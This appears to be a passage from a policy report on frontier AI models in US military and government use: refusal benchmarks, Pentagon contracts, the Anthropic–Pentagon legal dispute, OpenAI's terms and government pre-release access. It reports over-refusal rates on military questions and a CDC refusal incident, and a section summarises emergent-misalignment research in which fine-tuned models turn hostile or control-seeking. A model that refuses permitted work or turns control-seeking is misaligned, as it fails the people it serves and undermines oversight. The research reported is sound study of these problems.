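| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.2 answered about nine of the 221 questions. Microsoft put a model of that name into its secret and top-secret clouds in January 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI and the Pentagon signed the expanded contract. FitzGerald and colleagues tested the version that OpenAI sells to the public, so it is unknown whether the classified copy behaved the same way. If it did, that would explain why the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals.

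Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank answers to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, probably because of filters. FitzGerald and colleagues thought that a military customer could have such filters removed fairly easily. Refusals by the model itself are harder to change.

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, which is a good way to compare models but makes these rates much higher than soldiers would see in ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if public ones look unhelpful. They keep the veterans' questions private, though US military staff can ask to audit them.

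*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) got almost the opposite result. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. Average accuracy ranged from 81% for the weakest model to about 95% for the best. One question described an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asked for the main legal constraint. The correct answer was that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

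The two studies are compatible because they tested different tasks. Johns and colleagues removed violent wording so that it would not trigger safety filters, and the models only had to choose A, B or C. The few refusals they saw still clustered around military vocabulary. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". A model can therefore answer questions about the law of targeting and still refuse to help with planning.

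Most of the Pentagon's work is routine paperwork, so the true rate across the department is probably much closer to 1.7% than to 95%. It could be far higher for an intelligence analyst or a special forces planner. A random sample of real questions from GenAI.mil would give a better estimate than either test, but only the Pentagon can publish one.

Neither study measured whether a model refuses the requests it should. Johns and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure, and FitzGerald and colleagues argued for "zero refusals" in closed military models. A model that helped with anything, including an unlawful order, would score perfectly on refusals in both tests. A contract that specified minimal refusals would have the same flaw unless it also listed requests that the model must decline.

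### Side effects of further training

Further training may also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance, with the lower figure being the better guide to how far the problem spread.

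As a control, the same researchers trained models on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So the apparent purpose of the training examples mattered more than their content. This is mildly reassuring about models like Claude Gov, because a developer training a model to help cleared analysts would presumably present the work as legitimate, which is closer to the security course than to sabotage.

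Later work found that the damage depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations. An ordinary safety test of an altered model does not separate faults it already had from faults the training introduced, so the paper's proposed benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training. It also compares each altered model with one that received similar but harmless training, and reports refusals separately. Separate reporting matters for military models because the customer may have asked for fewer refusals.

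Tests of the public model are still useful. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training caused broad damage that was uneven across test questions. They could partly predict where the damage would appear from the model's internal activity before that training. Developers may also be able to prevent it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that suppressing one pattern of internal activity during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

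Further training can also fail to change what the customer cares about, such as how often the model refuses. EdgeRunner AI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on military material to make one of its military models. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the original refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions and the military version refused 96.7%.

None of this shows that Claude Gov or any OpenAI model for the Pentagon is misaligned. The experiments used training data chosen to cause trouble, and nobody has published a comparable study of a frontier developer's national-security model. But the experiments do mean that a good result for the public model does not fully cover its altered version. Someone has to repeat the tests on the version that analysts will use, including on subjects unrelated to the new training. Anthropic says it did the testing, but only people with the right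 clearance could check.

### Training on classified data

The models on classified networks have so far processed secret documents without being trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified material, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The article relies on a defense official's account to MIT Technology Review.

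The training would use a copy of the company's model in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials wanted to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder described discussions about the plan but did not report that any classified training had begun.

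A model trained on classified data could draw on events that never became public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggested that such a model could give more accurate and detailed answers about similar situations, but might also reveal secrets to people without the clearance to see them.

That danger exists even inside a top-secret network, where two analysts with the same clearance may have permission to see different files. A computer system can check a user's permissions before it opens a document, but once a model has learned from thousands of documents, it may reveal a fact from one of them to anyone who uses it. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would multiply the cost and leave each model with less to learn from.

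A model trained this way would probably have to stay on classified networks permanently, since its weights might contain secrets. The developer could not release it to the public or let outside researchers test it. Each time the developer produced a better public model, the Pentagon would have to repeat the classified training or keep using the old one. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, and repeating the training would add to the delay.

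## What did the Pentagon buy, and on what terms?

OpenAI won the first of the Pentagon's main contracts with frontier developers in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won matching ones in July. The buyer was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which supports AI projects across the armed services.

### Prototypes, up to $200 million each

OpenAI's contract is a "prototype other transaction agreement". Congress created other transactions so that agencies could try new technology without most of the rules that govern ordinary federal purchases. The two sides negotiate most of the terms. If the Pentagon chose the company through a competition and the prototype works, it can usually buy the finished product from that company without holding another competition. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award record, lists OpenAI's contract as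 openly competed and exempt from the usual cost-accounting standards.

The $200 million is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of that sum, when it made the award. HigherGov's copy of the contract record, last updated on 31 March 2026, still shows about $2 million committed. By then, the contract had been extended by a year to June 2027 and its potential value had risen by one dollar. The record is probably incomplete, because OpenAI and the Pentagon signed an expanded contract in February and public databases can leave out classified spending. But it doesn't show that OpenAI has received anything close to $200 million.

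Early coverage was more optimistic. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the contract's planned completion date of July 2026 with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread a large announced value over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. OpenAI's contract now looks much like those, with 1% committed and an extra year on the schedule. In July, Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the four contracts would total $800 million only if CDAO used all its options to extend them.

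The Pentagon wanted to buy AI agents. CDAO (2025) announced that the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows". Breaking Defense gave the example of planning a holiday, where a chatbot can suggest a hotel but an agent can also book it. A CDAO official described agents that would take over mundane office tasks, but the announcement also mentioned warfighting and intelligence.

Most staff got access to chatbots outside these contracts. CDAO was already providing commercial models to headquarters and combatant commands through an Army service, and to others through platforms such as Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the military uses to analyse battlefield data. The announcement did not promise the Pentagon any model before the public got it. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first" and wanted to adapt what the companies already sold.

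### Briefings, forecasts and exercises

The contracts also covered a good deal of advice. In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" and to exchange information with the Pentagon.

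The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models performed, how people were using them and where the technology was heading. Google would also hold classified and unclassified sessions on how US adversaries use AI, and run seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join Pentagon officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

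One purpose of the military briefings was to "inform development / release of technologies". Read broadly, this could mean that the Pentagon's needs might influence which models or features a company released and when. It might equally refer to releases of the prototypes. The published papers include no example of a company changing a public release because of a briefing.

The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of models they expected to build soon. The aim, according to the contracts, was to avoid "strategic surprise". This is a form of government-first access to information, since officials would learn about a model's abilities and risks before its public release.

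Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. She said their forecasts so far had little evidence and emphasised risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wanted the Pentagon to rely on independent assessments. Her objection is a good reason not to treat a company's forecast as a safety assessment. But a developer may be the only one who knows what a model can do before it leaves the company, so its forecasts could still give independent testers early warnings to check.

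Later amendments expanded the work, but the government blacked out the descriptions of the new products, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. It also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the documents from Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, where one would most likely appear.

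Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, but they list what the companies agreed to do. The released papers don't show how much of that work the companies have done.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

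Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two sentences in Anthropic's usage policy. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a special usage policy. By January 2026, this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It was looser than the exceptions Anthropic described publicly, which kept the ban on malicious hacking. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

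These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Claude Gov included a program that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything.

For most of 2025 the Pentagon didn't treat Anthropic's restrictions as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July contract. In the autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

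The Intercept instead places the break in talks over a follow-up deal to deploy Claude on classified networks. Claude was already running on those networks through Palantir, so the talks probably covered both the existing classified work and the new portal.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defense. The two threats contradicted each other, since the government would be treating Claude as a security risk in one case and as essential to national defense in the other.

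Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier that adds its own limits on military use takes some decisions away from people whom voters can remove. Congress and the courts determine what the military may do, and elected officials give the orders within those limits. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague enough to cause disputes in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would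 have to call them in real time to request an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on its product.

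Refusals add to this worry, since a new contract would not remove them. Michael cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, where Claude declined some prompts in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Even so, a commander would have reason to fear similar refusals in a war.

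Anthropic had separate reasons for its two prohibitions. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. A manufacturer is well placed to judge this because it knows how its product fails. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. Agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, for example, but until recently they lacked the staff to combine it into a profile of each person. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

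The company could also argue that it was asking for little. According to Amodei, it had accepted every other military use and never objected to a particular operation. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but he did not identify any attempt to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

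Anthropic's argument about weapons is weaker than it first appears. If the problem is reliability, the natural remedy is to require Claude to pass a test before anyone puts it in a weapon. Anthropic instead wanted a prohibition, and told the court that giving up its limits would betray its founding purpose. The company is entitled to that moral position, but better test results would not necessarily change it.

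The surveillance argument is stronger because it rests on a gap in the law. The Pentagon's answer that it would only do what is lawful doesn't rule out surveillance that is lawful only because Congress never considered it. Congress could close the gap with a statute. Until then, either the department or its supplier has to decide whether to allow such surveillance, and both have an interest in the outcome.

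### Two designations and two rulings

In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to bring two lawsuits because cases under the two laws go to different courts, and it won one and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
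| Court | federal district court, California | federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | struck down, 27 August 2026 | upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Pentagon's motive, according to the court | punishing Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | violated its rights | harmless |
| Position in early December 2026 | permanently blocked | in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

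Judge Lin, in California, found little support for the first designation. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim because Anthropic cannot access models it has delivered. It argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version.

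That danger is real in principle, because tests can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. But it applies to every closed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and in her order Judge Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

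The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. The law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, which the majority took to include arranging, operating or controlling it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates and on past refusals that the company had since fixed.

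The difference between the laws explains most, but not all, of the split. Both courts considered why the Pentagon acted and reached opposite conclusions from the same basic facts. Lin's view fits the sequence of events better. The Pentagon had worked with the two limits for a year and was still negotiating after the designation, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement. The appeals court's view has some support, since Hegseth made his threat in private two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to a contract term.

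Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No outlet had reported a decision by 3 December.

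Claims from either side can therefore mislead. The Intercept wrote in September that a judge had overturned the designation, but this was true only of the one in California. Michael's statement to CNBC in November that a federal appeals court had confirmed that Anthropic was a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)) was true only of the other designation. In practice, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and contracts. It cannot forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work, and the civilian agencies that Lin found to have acted unlawfully cannot enforce Trump's ban.

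Defense contractors have to work out which of their uses of Claude are affected. Mondaq advises that they need not remove it until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even before Lin's ruling, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Under the first designation, contractors could even use it to write software for a military system. Those who dropped Claude entirely after Hegseth's announcement therefore went further than the government was willing to defend in court.

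### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that it had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's.

The contract allows the use of OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the wording the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic, but sets limits. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. The Pentagon also may not use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

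These limits mostly repeat rules that already bind the Pentagon. If department policy allowed a weapon to fire without human control, the quoted clause would allow OpenAI's model to direct it. Current policy severely restricts such weapons but doesn't ban them, as Breaking Defense noted in 2025. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would apply regardless of department policy.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the contract's limits. The published text partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, which suggests the two sides meant that version. But the phrase "Department policy" has no date, and a future Pentagon lawyer could argue it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

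OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because the models run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on board. A cloud-only model couldn't control a drone that has lost its connection, but it could in principle send instructions to a drone with a working link.

The first version of the deal left much the same gap on surveillance that had worried Anthropic. By 2 March, within three days of announcing the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. This is a gain because it covers a practice that may otherwise be lawful. But the word "intentionally" still leaves out one of Amodei's examples, a model that gathers more about Americans than its user meant it to.

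The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. They would need a new agreement to do so, but intelligence agencies can already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's top-secret cloud.

OpenAI loosened its limits on weapons use while it worked with CDAO. When it won the 2025 contract, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that company policy prohibited using its models to develop or use any weapons. By February 2026, the published restriction covered only autonomous weapons, and only in some circumstances. OpenAI kept the newer limits in its July 2026 national-security principles and did not restore the general ban on weapons.

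In a message to his staff that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." He was writing about a rival, hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI did get a written limit on buying Americans' data, which Amodei had failed to get. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

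### How much can a developer insist on?

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer's power to set conditions depends on how easily the customer can switch to another developer. The Pentagon accepted the two prohibitions in early 2025, when it had few alternatives on classified networks. By February 2026 it had contracts with three other frontier developers, and Hegseth mentioned them when he made his threat. The 2025 contracts helped fund the competition that weakened Anthropic's position, whether or not CDAO intended this.

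The contrast with OpenAI also shows which conditions the Pentagon would accept. It agreed to written limits that repeated existing law, and to one on commercial data that may have gone further, but it rejected a supplier's claim to decide on its own that a lawful use was off limits. Given Michael's email, the two companies' texts may have been close by early March, so the dispute was probably as much about who could rule out lawful uses as about what the military would do.

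Even a condition that the Pentagon accepts is hard to enforce. Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the military uses Claude. OpenAI kept more control by running its own filters and placing staff with security clearances with the customer. Its stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which would be drastic during a war.

The appeals court's reasoning could make that control a liability. If a company can be a supply-chain risk because the way it trains its models might constrain the military, a company that runs and updates filters on a live classified system seems to be an even clearer case. The Pentagon does not appear to want to designate OpenAI. But unless the full court changes the ruling, any developer that negotiates over safeguards will know that refusing the Pentagon's terms could lead to a designation as well as the loss of a contract.

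The cost to Anthropic is still uncertain. The company told the California court that the measures, if fully enforced, would cut revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100% and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against this estimate, but the court blocked the widest measures within a month, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. Investors were not put off, and on 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, the largest such sum to date according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to defend the same principles in court.

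### Replacing one supplier with eight

The Pentagon still needed Claude after banning it. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. The war was also a factor in the appeals court's decision on 8 April not to suspend the second designation. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

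By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms with eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, for its IL6 and IL7 networks. The companies' usage terms are mostly unpublished. OpenAI had asked for its terms to be available to every company, but there is no evidence that Google or xAI asked for the same limits. Hegseth's January order suggests that "any lawful use" was the starting point for all the companies.

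Moving the work off Claude took longer than planned. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael estimated that about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude on 10 September. Mondaq gives a later deadline of 30 September, and Vincent reported that Michael expected to meet it. The court orders, which blocked part of the legal basis for the removal, may have caused some of the delay.

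No public record confirms that the move is complete. In November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, and he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". His answer suggests that the classified work has moved, but does not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

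In the same interview, Michael said Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic's general usage policy does contain such rules, but his account omits the company's last known offer, which was to drop all its restrictions except its two prohibitions.

Michael is more persuasive on the wider lesson. He told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. He presumably meant the military's main classified systems, such as Maven, because OpenAI's models had been available in Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds since early 2025. His solution is to keep several models available and choose among them by task.

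Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them refuses to allow a use, raises its prices or falls behind. This works only when a replacement is already installed, tested and connected to the software that soldiers use. In February 2026, the Pentagon had contracts with four frontier developers and still needed more than six months to replace one of them.

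## How did US agencies get access before public release?

US officials got early access to models through voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and direct intervention that month in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts did not entitle it to any model before the public. The testing agreements let officials examine models, while the interventions let them influence who else could use a model but did not put it on an agency's own network.

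### Testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models, MeriTalk reported. The department's US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would get major new models before and after release. The Trump administration replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements to reflect its priorities. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements, bringing the number of developers to five.

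Reuters noted that the announcement did not mention Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. But CAISI had reportedly been testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview a month earlier, so the dispute did not stop the company from working with another department.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, the models might refuse test requests, and testers would learn little about what the models could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

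The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can presumably use secret material that they could not load onto a company's servers. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and CAISI collects feedback from national-security specialists across government through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it runs. Someone from a defense or intelligence agency could therefore have examined an unreleased model before the executive order.

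CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May. They covered both unreleased models and models already on sale, and NIST did not say how many there were of each.

As far as the published descriptions show, these agreements gave officials only testing access. NIST describes evaluation, research and information-sharing, and hopes for "voluntary product improvements". A developer can therefore read CAISI's findings and release the model unchanged, and CAISI has no say over who the customers are.

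The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. Meta, for example, is not among the five developers.

### Executive Order 14409

A May draft of the executive order of 2 June 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

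The signed order includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a website on law and national security, lists the clause as an addition, while Tillipman writes that it was already in the draft.

The order applies only to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their ability to carry out cyber operations. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests and decide how well a model must perform on them to be covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

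The order then told officials to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as power networks and banks.

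Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Just Security noted that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. If a company gave officials 30 days and its partners another 60, the public would wait 90 days, as long as the government review in the abandoned draft.

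Developers' participation under the order is voluntary, but, as Tillipman observes, the NSA can designate a model as covered without a request from its developer. The agency could buy an account for a public model, test it and then designate it. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to challenge an assessment in court.

Tillipman argues that this was the wrong design. CAISI already had the agreements and the experience, and it belongs to an agency whose job is to publish standards. She proposes that CAISI publish the method and accredit outside testers, and that the NSA contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. Her proposal is sensible, but she acknowledges that CAISI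 would need more money and a firmer legal basis.

The order is less clear about which kind of access officials get. The Congressional Research Service reads the 30 days as time for testing, but the order uses the word "access" and leaves the requirements on "use" to the framework. Nothing in the published text would stop the framework from letting an agency do real work with the model during those 30 days or keep it afterwards.

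The order also directed CISA to help agencies, local authorities and organisations such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Three days later, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 directed the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Neither document guarantees these users access to a model before its public release.

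Under the order, a developer that joins the framework chooses its other early partners together with the government, at least on paper. Before June 2026, developers could choose them alone.

### June and July 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool against Anthropic. Two weeks after that, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

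| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group, after 14 days |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
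| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models, after 18 days |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly approves a broad launch of GPT-5.6, 12 days into the preview |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 goes on commercial release, 13 days after the preview began |
| August | OpenAI's federal customers get GPT-5.6 |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off too, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals.

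Anthropic's stronger model, Mythos 5, returned first, on 26 June, for what the company called "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5, the version it had made safer for general use, stayed offline. This order suggests that officials considered who was using the models, not just how dangerous each model was. A short list of organisations is much easier to check than the whole public.

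Security experts disputed the reason for the restriction. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the alarm, saying its chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon, though he added there was "some truth to it". He was talking about the earlier Mythos model, so his remark does little to justify withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. Officials may, however, have had classified evidence that Stamos had not seen.

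The restriction gave officials compulsory control over Anthropic's customers. It did not give them a model to test or use, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but was instead launching a limited preview "at the request of the US government". OpenAI did not think Sol, the version in the preview, crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capability. It told customers to expect wider access within weeks and said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

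Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the 20 or so customers. In an announcement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI only sent officials a list. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved the customers. Approval seems more likely, since OpenAI also warned against a lasting "government access process", which it probably wouldn't have done if it only had to tell officials who the customers were.

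Before the launch, OpenAI also showed officials its plans and what the models could do. This gave officials early information and possibly a chance to test the models, but OpenAI did not say that any agency could use Sol in its work. Officials helped decide who would get GPT-5.6 first, and OpenAI's federal customers got it weeks after private businesses did.

The order's voluntary system did not exist yet when these two episodes took place. Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework and the threshold, so in June nobody outside government could have known whether Fable 5 or Sol counted as a covered model. The Commerce Department relied on separate powers over exports, and OpenAI agreed to a request. Commentators have nonetheless tended to conflate the order with these episodes. For example, Reddy (2026) wrote on 2 July, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, that the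 government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two leading models within weeks.

### Who chooses the customers?

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and writes that the government now made this decision through a programme called Gold Eagle. Until then, Anthropic had decided who could join Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving organisations access to Mythos, and OpenAI had decided who could join Daybreak, its programme for security work. Both companies now needed government approval for their lists of participants.

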